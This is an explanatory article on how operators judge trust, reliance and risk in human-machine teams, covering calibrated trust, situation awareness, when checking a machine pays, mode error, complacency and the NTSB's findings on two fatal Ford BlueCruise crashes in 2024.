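# How people judge a machine's state and the risk of relying on it in human-machine teams

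## What do trust, risk and vulnerability mean in a human-machine team?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more partly autonomous machines that depend on each other to finish a task. Examples include a pilot and an autopilot, or a ship's officers and the navigation system that holds their course. Someone in the team must judge whether the machine is fit for the job, what will happen if it errs, and who will get hurt. Psychologists and engineers have studied that judgement for decades, mostly in defence, aviation, shipping, nuclear power and driving. They use words such as trust, reliance, risk and vulnerability in narrower senses than people do in everyday speech.

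*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a simple laboratory task that illustrates most of these terms. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates sent uncrewed vehicles on search missions. On each mission, the screen showed a map with a search area and two vehicles, which might travel over land, on water or through the air. Each vehicle had scores for how long it would take to arrive, how easily outsiders could discover it, and how much fuel it would burn. A panel on the screen showed how much weight each score carried for that mission. Symbols on the map marked rain and other conditions, which mattered only if they lay on a vehicle's route. A decision aid called the Recommender then recommended one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B, and the participant had at most 25 seconds to choose.

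The Recommender was right on 75 percent of missions, so a participant could make a mistake either by accepting Plan A when it was the worse vehicle or by rejecting it when it was the better one. Over 200 missions, a participant who accepted every recommendation would send the wrong vehicle about 50 times, compared with about 150 times for one who rejected every recommendation. To make fewer than 50 mistakes, a participant had to work out which recommendations were wrong.

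The person at the screen is the operator, meaning whoever supervises, directs or takes advice from the machine. The operator needs to judge the machine's state: what it is doing, in which mode, with what inputs and toward what goal, and whether it is operating within the conditions it can handle. The last is the hard one to judge here, because a wrong Plan A can look just like a right one.

### Trust and reliance

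Two definitions of trust dominate the research. The first comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people who work together. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The definition covers only parties that seem to act with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but by this definition doesn't trust the rain, because no other party is involved.

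Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, applied the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where an agent is a person or a machine that acts on someone's behalf. This definition drops the condition about having a will, and it deliberately replaces willingness with an attitude. Lee and See follow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator might believe that the Recommender has mostly been right so far, trust it to help on this mission too, intend to take its advice, and then choose Plan A.

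Mayer and colleagues point out that being willing to be vulnerable involves no risk, but acting on that willingness does. A supervisor may think highly of an employee for years without risking anything until she hands the employee an important account. Researchers on machines call this kind of action reliance, which means acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trusting a machine can lead someone to send the wrong vehicle only if they rely on it.

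Mayer and colleagues also propose that a person weighs their trust in the other party against the risk they see in the situation, and takes the risk if the trust is greater. Two operators who trust a machine equally may therefore treat it differently because one faces a more dangerous task.

People also rely on machines they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, an operator busy with many other tasks may accept a machine's advice because there is no time to do anything else. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, therefore doubt that researchers can infer trust from how often people accept advice, since people under a heavy workload have to accept it. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean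 to use it but have no time to switch it on.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

The usual aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do in the present conditions. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. More trust is therefore not always better. If the Recommender ignored rain on every mission, it would be predictable, but the operator would be right not to trust it in wet weather.

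They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the machine can do. Specificity is how far the trust attaches to a particular function, mode or moment instead of to the machine as a whole. Suppose the Recommender were right 95 percent of the time on easy missions and 55 percent of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. An operator who thought it 75 percent reliable throughout would be correct on average, but would trust it too little on easy missions and too much on hard ones, where it did little better than a coin toss. Much of the difficulty in judging a machine comes from variation like this, which averages can hide.

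Poor calibration leads to two kinds of failure, which Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on a machine, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of a machine, and they say false alarms commonly cause it. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for how this affects the people left in charge. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

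Experimenters have since narrowed the two words so that they can count them. In the vehicle experiment, misuse means accepting a piece of wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting a piece of right advice. The rest of the discussion uses these narrow senses, but under them a person can misuse a machine without overtrusting it. An operator who knows that the Recommender is right 75 percent of the time, but cannot tell good advice from bad, does best to accept all of it, which produces about 50 cases of misuse in 200 missions. Researchers therefore need more than a count of misuse to show that people trusted the machine too much.

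### Risk, uncertainty and vulnerability

In the vehicle task, the two mistakes are equally bad because either one sends the worse vehicle. Outside the laboratory, one mistake is usually worse than the other. Suppose a machine reports that a stretch of water is clear of swimmers, and such reports are right 75 percent of the time. Accepting a wrong report could kill someone, while rejecting a right one causes a delay.

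Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *M* the loss from accepting wrong advice, and *D* the loss from rejecting right advice. Accepting the advice has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*) × *M* is smaller than *p* × *D*. At *p* = 0.75, this holds when *M* is less than three times *D*. A death is far more than three times as bad as a delay, so the operator should reject the report or check it first, even though three out of four reports are right. An experimenter who counted those rejections would record a great deal of disuse, although the operator responded sensibly to a change in the stakes and still has the same estimate of the machine.

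Uncertainty, in this example, is not knowing whether the report is right. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Vulnerability is how badly a particular person would fare if the machine they depend on failed, whereas the other two terms don't identify who would be harmed. Greenberg and Marble complain that engineers tend to replace vulnerability with risk or uncertainty, which fit more easily into a probability calculation, and that this leaves out the personal side. They ask whether "I trust the machine to fold my laundry" means that the speaker accepts being worse off if the machine fails, or only that the speaker expects it to succeed. Only the first meaning involves vulnerability. They also count worry and disappointment as harms, which seems fair for someone who has to watch a machine all day, though it makes vulnerability harder to measure.

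Team risk is a wider quantity that covers the chance and size of harm to the task, team members and bystanders if the machine errs. Different people can bear different parts of that risk. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, cite an estimate by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that an army supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks behind it would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The soldiers who stay at base benefit, but those in the lead truck are not necessarily safer, and they now depend on what the trucks behind them do when something blocks the road.

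Bystanders can suffer the worst harm. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona. Konaev and colleagues report that the system had recognised pedestrians very well in simulation but performed poorly when people behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking beside a bicycle. The woman had made no decision about the machine, so neither definition of trust describes her position. An operator who considers only their own willingness to take a risk overlooks the risk to people like her.

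At the other extreme, the operator of an uncrewed vehicle sits at a desk, physically safe from anything the vehicle does. The operator can still fail at the task and have to answer for it, and the US Defense Department's principles hold people responsible for what its machines do. The students in the vehicle experiment had less to lose. They received course credit and could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. These stakes are much lower than those in a convoy or on a road, but stakes of this size can still change behaviour, as Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found with a similar task in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*.

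### Situation awareness

To judge any of this, an operator has to keep track of what is going on, which is usually called situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the usual account of it in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also uses her account. It has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

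On a mission where arrival time carries 80 percent of the weight, the Recommender might pick a boat over an aircraft. At the first level, the operator notices a rain symbol on the boat's route. At the second, the operator understands that rain slows the boat and that a delay outweighs nearly everything else on this mission. At the third, the operator foresees that the boat will now arrive after the aircraft, which makes Plan B the better choice. A person can stop at any level, and many who miss the right answer will have seen the symbol.

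The same three levels apply to the machine. An operator who knows about the rain also needs to know whether the Recommender has taken it into account. If the arrival time on the screen already includes the delay, an operator who adds it again will reject good advice. Designers have built displays to meet this need, most prominently with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sorts what a machine should show into its own three levels.

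### Are "team" and "trust" the right words?

Some researchers think this vocabulary credits machines with qualities they lack. The US military describes intelligent machines as "trusted partners" to their operators, but Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that existing systems were still largely tools. Greenberg and Marble go further. They start from the three qualities that, according to Mayer and colleagues, lead one person to trust another: ability, benevolence and integrity. They argue that a machine can be neither kind nor malicious and has no principles of its own. That leaves ability, which for a machine means performing reliably. Machines also have "nothing to lose, and nothing to gain". A colleague who lets others down may feel bad or lose their good opinion, but a machine will not. Greenberg and Marble would therefore speak of calibrating reliance instead of trust, by comparing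 the reliability a person perceives with the reliability the machine has demonstrated.

The National Academies committee defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and pursue a common goal. It defends using the word for people and machines because a machine can fill such a role. Calling a machine a teammate does not make it human or the equal of a human, and does not take control away from people. The committee warns against giving machines human-like features, because people already see them as more human than they are. It prefers to compare machine teammates to working animals, since people and animals make good teams.

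The comparison with dogs answers only half of the objection. It shows that a team member need not be human, but a dog still has something to lose. It can get hurt, and as Greenberg and Marble themselves observe, it responds keenly to how people feel about it.

A better reply for "trust" comes from the definitions. Both place the vulnerability in the person who trusts, and neither requires the other party to have anything at stake. The operator who chooses Plan A depends on the Recommender and will be worse off if it is wrong, even if the Recommender has nothing at stake. "Trust" describes the operator's attitude to that dependence and implies nothing about the machine's inner life.

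Part of the objection still holds, because people have grounds for trusting a colleague that they lack with a machine. Someone unsure of a colleague's skill can still count on the colleague's goodwill, or on the colleague knowing that others depend on them. Lee and See accept that machines have neither. The closest substitute they find is the purpose the designers built in, but the designers may never have imagined the operator's current situation.

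Calling a partner a teammate rather than a tool also affects how people communicate with it. Greenberg and Marble describe a 2019 experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which some participants worked with a partner as a teammate and others directed it as they would a tool. The first group sent more messages about the task, whether the partner was a person or a machine. But participants sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to human partners, so even those with a machine teammate did not treat it quite like a human one.

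The two sides nearly agree on what the operator has to do. Although Greenberg and Marble have doubts about the vocabulary, they conclude that people who work with a machine must be able to assess its state, and with it the risk in the teamwork and their own vulnerability to the machine's mistakes.

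## What must a person know about a machine to judge the risk of relying on it?

Suppose a small passenger ferry steers itself across a harbour. Cameras and radar detect other boats, and a program plots a course around them. An operator on shore supervises the ferry through a screen and can stop it at any time. Before leaving a crossing to the machine, the operator has to judge how likely it is to make a mistake, how serious the consequences would be, and whether anyone could correct the mistake in time. The course on the screen is rarely enough to judge this, just as Plan A was not enough in the vehicle task.

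### The machine's state

The National Academies committee compared seven published accounts of what people need to know about a machine they supervise. Most include what the machine is doing, its mode, its goals and its progress toward them, but they differ on the rest. Eight items bear most directly on risk:

| Item | What the operator learns from it | Example on the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which jobs the machine is doing and which it leaves to people | In one mode it steers around boats; in another it only holds a heading |
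| Health and inputs | Whether its parts work and its data are complete and recent | Salt covers a camera lens |
| Goal | What it is trying to achieve, and whether the operator wants the same thing | It aims to arrive on time, while the operator wants it to keep well clear of kayaks |
| Method | How it reaches a decision, and what it may overlook | It recognises boats by their outline, so it may miss a swimmer |
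| Limits | Which conditions it can handle | Waves of up to one metre |
| Reliability in the present conditions | How often it goes wrong on crossings like this one | It makes far more mistakes in fog |
| Next action | What it will do if nobody intervenes | It will turn left after the next buoy |
| Time left to intervene | Whether the operator can still prevent harm | In 20 seconds it will be too close to a yacht to stop |

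An operator who looks at only one item can easily misjudge the risk. If the ferry is only holding a heading, it will not steer around a yacht in its path, even if every camera is clean and every part works.

Inputs are easy to overlook because a machine can work as designed and still act on bad data. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, uses the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as an example. Its MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. The AOA Disagree warning tells pilots that this sensor and a second one like it are giving different readings. A pilot who sees the warning has reason to doubt whatever the software does next, even if the software has no fault.

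Facts about a machine's inputs can also help a person judge a particular piece of its advice. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) used data from an experiment in which people searched an aerial image for a red circle. On each search, they chose whether an automated assistant or a human commander would give them an arrow to guide them. The assistant gave its arrow at once, but 30 percent of its arrows pointed to a random place. The commander's arrow was always right but took five seconds to appear. Before choosing, participants could see cues, such as the number of sensors and the age of the data, that might help them judge whether to rely on the assistant for that search.

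In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) distinguishes general confidence in a machine from confidence in it in the present situation. To judge the second, she suggests asking whether the machine is working, is getting good data, is within the conditions its programmers planned for, and will act in ways that meet the operator's goals. An operator can't answer these questions from general figures. Endsley cites California reports on how far self-driving test cars travelled per disengagement, which is when the system stops driving and a person takes over. In 2017 the figure was 5,596 miles for Waymo, 208 for Nissan and 4.5 for Mercedes-Benz. These averages would help a lot in choosing between the cars, but a person riding in one couldn't use them to judge whether the next mile was likely to go badly.

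Even a reliability figure for the present conditions combines several kinds of error. The National Academies committee draws on a model by Endsley and Jones (2012), which separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether the chosen action will work. The ferry's radar might miss a kayak. The program might detect the kayak but take it for a buoy, or recognise it but wrongly expect it to stay where it is. Or the program might get all of this right and turn too late. An operator who knows which of these mistakes is likely knows what to check, but a figure like "90 percent reliable" doesn't show which it is.

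In the National Academies committee's comparison, none of the seven accounts lists the time left to intervene as a separate item. That seems an important gap, because an operator can understand a machine perfectly and still be too late to stop it. The committee describes operations so fast, or with so much data, that nobody expects a person to step in before an error happens. People can then only switch the machine off or change how it behaves in future.

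Ordinary computer users may face a milder form of the problem when they give a long task to a program that works largely on its own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that these users often cannot keep up, because they have to pursue their own goal while also approving the program's actions, assessing its accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing the consequences.

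### Performance, process and purpose

Most of the eight items describe a machine at one moment. Lee and See take a longer view of what grounds a person has for trusting it, using three categories that Lee and Moray proposed in 1992. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

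Knowing a machine's purpose can alert a person to a danger that the machine's present state may not reveal. Suppose the ferry company moves its ferry from a sheltered harbour to a river mouth with strong tides. The screen may show a healthy machine in the right mode with good data, because nobody designed it to measure tides. An operator who knows what conditions the designers had in mind has reason to worry despite what the screen shows.

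The three categories also help an operator reason about conditions in which the machine has never operated. Lee and See point out that people infer one kind of information from another. If the operator knows that the ferry depends heavily on its cameras, which is a fact about process, they can expect poor performance in fog before the first foggy crossing. They could not learn that from a record of 1,000 safe crossings in sunshine. The operator can also find a problem by reasoning in the other direction, from performance. If the company describes the ferry as cautious around small boats, but the operator keeps seeing it pass close to kayaks, the description is wrong or something has changed.

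Lee and See expect trust that rests on several of these grounds to be more stable than trust that rests on one. Stable trust can still be mistaken, and people who have it may stop looking for evidence. In field studies that Zuboff published in 1988, operators' trust in new technology began with trial and error, moved on to an understanding of how it worked, and ended in something like faith. Such faith is unreliable when the machine changes. Endsley notes in her 2019 talk that the makers of machines that learn may update them every month, week or even day, so training an operator once isn't enough. After an update, both the machine's record and the operator's understanding of its method may be out of date.

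The list of state items covers the machine's current condition, which Lee and See's categories can miss. For example, a ferry with an excellent record, a sound method and a suitable purpose may still have salt on its lens.

### The task and the team

Almost everything so far concerns knowledge about the machine, which Endsley calls agent awareness in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*. Endsley argues that people in human-machine teams also need taskwork awareness and teamwork awareness. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* describes taskwork as the work a team has to get done, such as rescuing people from a burning building, and teamwork as how the members work together to do it, for example by communicating and managing conflict.

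On the ferry, taskwork awareness includes knowing about the weather, the other boats and the number of passengers. These conditions can change the risk even when the machine's state stays the same. For example, a faulty camera poses a much greater risk during a regatta than in an empty harbour.

Teamwork awareness includes knowing who is responsible for what, and whether they are able to do it. Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teams*, say that members need to understand each other's tasks and needs, watch each other's performance to catch mistakes early, and help when someone is struggling. If the operator and the dock crew each assume that the other is watching for kayaks, nobody will be watching. Human teams guard against this by having the receiver repeat a message and the sender confirm it. Hagemann and colleagues recommend the same for teams with machines, but they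 note that nobody had yet studied its effects there and that it might be disruptive. They describe an ideal way of working but do not test it.

People also need to know their own state. The National Academies committee mentions fatigue, heavy workload and lack of training as reasons to shift a task to another team member. An operator supervising four ferries may see at once that one is in trouble but have no attention to spare for it.

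Endsley's scheme therefore adds the setting and the people to Lee and See's account of the machine. Their account adds the grounds for an operator's belief to her scheme. Two operators can both believe that the ferry is safe in rain, but one who has watched it make 50 wet crossings has better grounds than one who heard it from a salesman.

### When does checking pay?

An operator who has doubts about a machine can accept its output, reject it, or verify it by checking it against other information before acting. The ferry's operator might slow the ferry and compare its planned course with data from a separate harbour radar. This takes time and attention, so it isn't worth doing on every crossing.

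Let *p* now be the chance that the machine is wrong, whereas in the earlier example about swimmers it was the chance that the machine was right. Let *d* be the chance that a check finds the error in time to correct it, *L* the loss if nobody corrects it, and *k* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the operator pays *k* for certain and still suffers the loss from any error that the check misses, so the expected cost is *k* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

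*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

This assumes that correcting an error takes no time or resources once someone has found it, and that a check never leads the operator to reject a correct course of action.

For example, we can treat waiting for the commander in the search experiment as a check on the assistant. The assistant was wrong 30 percent of the time, the commander was never wrong, and waiting took five seconds. Waiting saved time on average if a misleading arrow would have delayed the searcher by more than about 17 seconds, since 0.3 × 17 is just over 5.

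For the ferry, suppose that the machine plots a dangerous course on 2 percent of crossings overall. Fog covers the harbour on 5 percent of crossings, and on those the machine is wrong 30 percent of the time. Fog then accounts for three quarters of all its errors, and in clear weather it is wrong on only about one crossing in 190. Let *d* be 0.8, *L* be 100 and *k* be 5, in whatever units the company uses to count its losses. The operator could follow any of three policies, with these average costs per crossing:

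| Policy | Cost of checking | Loss from uncorrected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always check | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Check only in fog | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.05 |

An operator who knows only the 2 percent average would calculate that a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 100, or 1.6. Checking itself adds a loss of 5, so they would never check. But a check prevents an average loss of 24 in fog and about 0.4 in clear weather. An operator who knows this can check only in fog, which cuts the average loss from 2.0 to 1.05 without any improvement in the machine.

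Knowing a machine's average reliability isn't enough to decide when to check it. A second ferry might also be wrong on 2 percent of crossings, but equally often in every kind of weather. Checking it would never be worthwhile, even in fog, so the operator should treat it differently from the first ferry.

Relying on the average can also lead to too much checking. If a mistake cost 500 instead of 100, an operator who knew only the average would check every crossing, at an average cost of 7.0, compared with 4.25 for checking only in fog. Once a mistake costs more than about 1,190, checking is worthwhile even on a clear day, so the weather no longer affects the decision.

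To gain any of this, the operator has to know both that there is fog (taskwork awareness) and that fog affects this machine (agent awareness). An operator who sees the fog but thinks the ferry steers mainly by radar will let it carry on. The National Academies committee therefore calls for better ways to show people when it is appropriate to rely on a machine and turn to other tasks, and when they need to intervene. Designers can put some of this information on a display, and some machines also report a confidence level.

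### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each crossing separately, but errors often occur together. Suppose the company runs two of the fog-prone ferries at the same time. If their errors were independent, both would go wrong about once in 2,500 pairs of crossings. But they sail in the same fog, so both go wrong about once in 220, even if fog is the only shared cause of their errors. Two accidents at once may be much more than twice as bad as one if the harbour has a single rescue boat. The operator may also be unable to check both ferries in time, and someone directing several uncrewed aircraft would face the same problem on a larger scale.

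The value of *d* is also hard to know. An operator who checks the ferry's course using the ferry's fogged camera will probably miss the same kayak the machine missed. Suppose *d* is 0.1 in fog but the operator believes it is 0.8. Checking in fog then leaves an average cost of 2.1 per crossing, slightly more than never checking, even though the operator would feel safer for having looked.

People seem to misjudge how good their checks are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw machines that did work for them, including writing code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. The study was small, and checking code is very different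 from watching a ferry, but the result suggests that an operator's feeling of having checked properly is weak evidence that *d* is high.

Lebiere and colleagues point out that an attacker could make a machine less accurate without changing what its display shows about its performance. An operator who checked only the display would then find nothing wrong.

*L* also doesn't identify who suffers the loss. The operator does the checking, but a kayaker may be the one injured. A check in fog is worth 24 to everyone together, but if the operator would personally bear only 10 of the 100, it is worth 2.4 to them. That is too little to justify the effort, so they have a reason to skip the check. The formula gives the right answer for the team only if *L* includes the harm to passengers and bystanders, and it provides no way to weigh a death against a late ferry.

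Finally, an operator can include in the formula only the dangers that someone has thought of. If the ferry has never sailed in snow, its record contains no errors in snow. Even a few error-free crossings in snow would not be very reassuring, because a machine that errs on one snowy crossing in ten still has a 35 percent chance of completing ten without a mistake. Knowing how the machine works helps, since an operator who knows about the cameras might expect trouble in snow as well as in fog, but some weaknesses will surprise the designers too. The National Academies committee notes that some machines cannot detect when they are near their limits, so the machine may give no warning.

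## Why do people lose track of what a machine is doing?

Operators can know which facts about a machine matter and still be wrong about them when it fails. Some are mistaken about which mode the machine is in. Some have stopped checking because it has worked well for years. Others supervise a machine that does so much of the work that they can no longer take over in time. Accidents often combine these problems, and a few involve the worse problem of machine behaviour that nobody told the operators about.

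### Mode error

Many machines respond differently to the same command depending on their mode. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods examined mode error, which happens when people lose track of the mode and do something that would have been right in another one.

People usually lose track of a machine's mode in stages. An operator forms a belief about the mode, often because they selected it themselves. The belief becomes wrong when the mode changes, or is wrong from the start because they selected a different mode by mistake. The operator then acts, or decides not to act, based on the mode they have in mind. The machine may behave much as they expect for a while, so they have no reason to check the mode again. Someone who thinks the harbour ferry is steering around boats, when it is only holding a heading, will notice nothing odd until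 a yacht appears in its path.

Investigators thought a mode error might explain the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. The crew probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered 33 on the autopilot. But the autopilot was in a mode where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast.

Sarter and Woods expected mode errors to become more common as machines gained more modes and began to switch between them without a command. Operators could work out an older machine's mode by remembering the last button they had pressed, but they have to keep watching a newer one to know its mode.

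Ford's BlueCruise, which steers, brakes and accelerates on highways while the driver supervises, shows how much a driver's response to a mode change depends on learning of it. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the system. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a hands-required mode for other roads. On one trip in February 2024, it switched twice from hands-free to hands-required. Each time, an alert appeared on the instrument panel and the driver had his hands on the wheel within two seconds.

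The cruise control can also slow down for a stationary vehicle, but only below 65 mph. Above that speed, it ignores stationary vehicles, which Ford defines as those the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a vehicle, and braking hard for no reason endangers the cars behind. The threshold applies in both modes, so a driver who passes 65 mph loses this protection even though the mode stays the same. Ford did not specifically mention the threshold in the owner's manual.

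### Complacency

Operators become complacent when a machine has been reliable for so long that checking it seems wasteful. A new operator checks the machine often and finds nothing wrong. Each check takes attention and appears to achieve nothing, so the operator checks less. Skipping a check rarely causes a problem, because the machine is nearly always right. Eventually the operator checks so rarely that a failure can start and cause harm before the next check.

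In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, the operator's estimate of *p*, the chance that the machine is wrong, has drifted towards zero. Personal experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose that, on average, a car meets a stopped vehicle it cannot detect once every 100,000 miles. A driver would have about an 89 percent chance of covering 12,000 miles without meeting one. Over that distance, most drivers would notice no difference between this car and one without the weakness.

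BlueCruise could mislead a driver even more. Ford's definition of "stationary" excludes any vehicle the sensors have detected moving, so the cruise control can still slow down at high speed for traffic that comes to a halt ahead. A driver who has seen this many times could reasonably conclude that it stops for stopped cars.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh produced complacency in the laboratory in 1993. Participants had to notice when a machine failed to correct engine faults, while doing two other tasks by hand. Those whose machine was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than those whose machine alternated between being more and less reliable. People seem to have learned that they could look elsewhere when the machine's reliability stayed the same.

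Looking away from a machine can be reasonable. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even an ideal observer with several things to watch would miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the operator checked the machine less often than its reliability and the stakes justified. Similarly, counts of misuse alone don't prove overtrust.

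Expecting nothing to happen also makes hazards harder to see. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people briefly watched road scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. Victor and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers can also notice a hazard ahead and still do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it.

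### The automation conundrum

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes the automation conundrum: the more a machine does, and the more reliably it does it, the less able its supervisors are to step in when it fails. Complacency is part of the reason, but conscientious supervisors would have trouble too. Someone supervising a car that steers itself has to gather by watching alone what a driver learns about the road from each steering correction. Such watching is dull and hard to keep up. When the machine fails, supervisors must notice the failure, understand the situation, foresee what will happen and then act, perhaps with skills they have barely used for months. They also get less practice at this as the machine improves, because it fails less often.

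Missing more failures can offset much of the gain from a more reliable machine. If *f* is the chance that the machine fails on a trip and *m* is the chance that the supervisor doesn't catch the failure in time, the chance of an uncaught failure is *f* × *m*. Suppose the machine fails on one trip in 100 and the supervisor misses a tenth of the failures, so one trip in 1,000 has an uncaught failure. Engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable, but the supervisor now misses half the failures. One trip in 2,000 then has an uncaught failure, so the team is only twice as safe. If the supervisor missed every failure, the team would be no safer than before.

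The conundrum implies that designers who improve a machine will expect too much of the team if they assume the supervisor will stay as alert as before. This doesn't mean that better machines make things worse overall.

Some of the best evidence comes from cars. Reagan and colleagues reported in 2025 that drivers did considerably more unrelated things while driving with a carmaker's later systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones. According to a 2024 paper by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, systems that share the steering with the driver hold the centre of the lane less precisely but keep the driver more engaged. The NTSB, which cites both papers, suggests that drivers rely less on this steering because they can feel that it is imperfect.

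Deliberately making a machine worse is an awkward remedy. A speaker at a 2021 National Academies meeting recommended a milder version, in which the machine helps diagnose a problem but a person makes the decision. The speaker warned that this reduces the machine's benefits as well as the harm from its failures.

Automatic emergency braking avoids much of the problem because the person drives and the machine monitors for a collision, rather than the other way around. Each is better suited to that role. At a 2026 hearing that the Associated Press covered, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said emergency braking had proven effective at reducing deaths, whereas hands-free systems were mainly a convenience.

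### The two BlueCruise crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, with its BlueCruise driver-assistance system in hands-free mode. Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver and slightly injured the Ford's.

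The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford saw it and changed lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column tracked his eyes, and the car sounded a chime and showed a warning 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds. Each alert meant he had looked away from the road for at least five continuous seconds.

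After the last alert he looked back at the road, but only briefly. In the final five seconds he glanced at it three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and spent the other four seconds looking at the screen. He later told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

During those five seconds, the driver monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for five unbroken seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It measured where his eyes pointed, which is at best the first step towards situation awareness. A 2006 simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens suggests that such brief glances are of little use. Hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just as drivers looked up from something inside the car. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds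 on average to respond and crashed more often than those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, who took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

The Philadelphia crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95. According to the state police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another Mach-E, also in hands-free mode, hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, where the speed limit was 45. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing on the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car. The Ford's driver had minor injuries.

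The driver had received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her as looking through the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another driver sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held near the top of the wheel. The monitor consistently recorded that he was looking at the road.

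The board estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. The board concluded that impairment, probable phone use, speeding and overreliance on BlueCruise had combined. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending at the time of the hearing.

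Data from the Philadelphia car also show that two seconds before impact, its sensors were still tracking a car that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. They detected the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 49 feet away. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, that a detected object was a real threat, and the recorded confidence was 0. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

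Ford's representatives told investigators that they would not expect current sensors to trigger braking for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. Drivers had little chance of knowing this. At the hearing, the board's vice chair, Michael Graham, complained that carmakers disclose such weaknesses only in the owner's manual, which many people never read in full. The final report suggests that even a careful reader would have missed this weakness. Ford said in the manual that the car could detect stationary vehicles at any speed and warned about vehicles without tail lights at night, but did not specifically describe the car's limited ability to respond to stationary vehicles.

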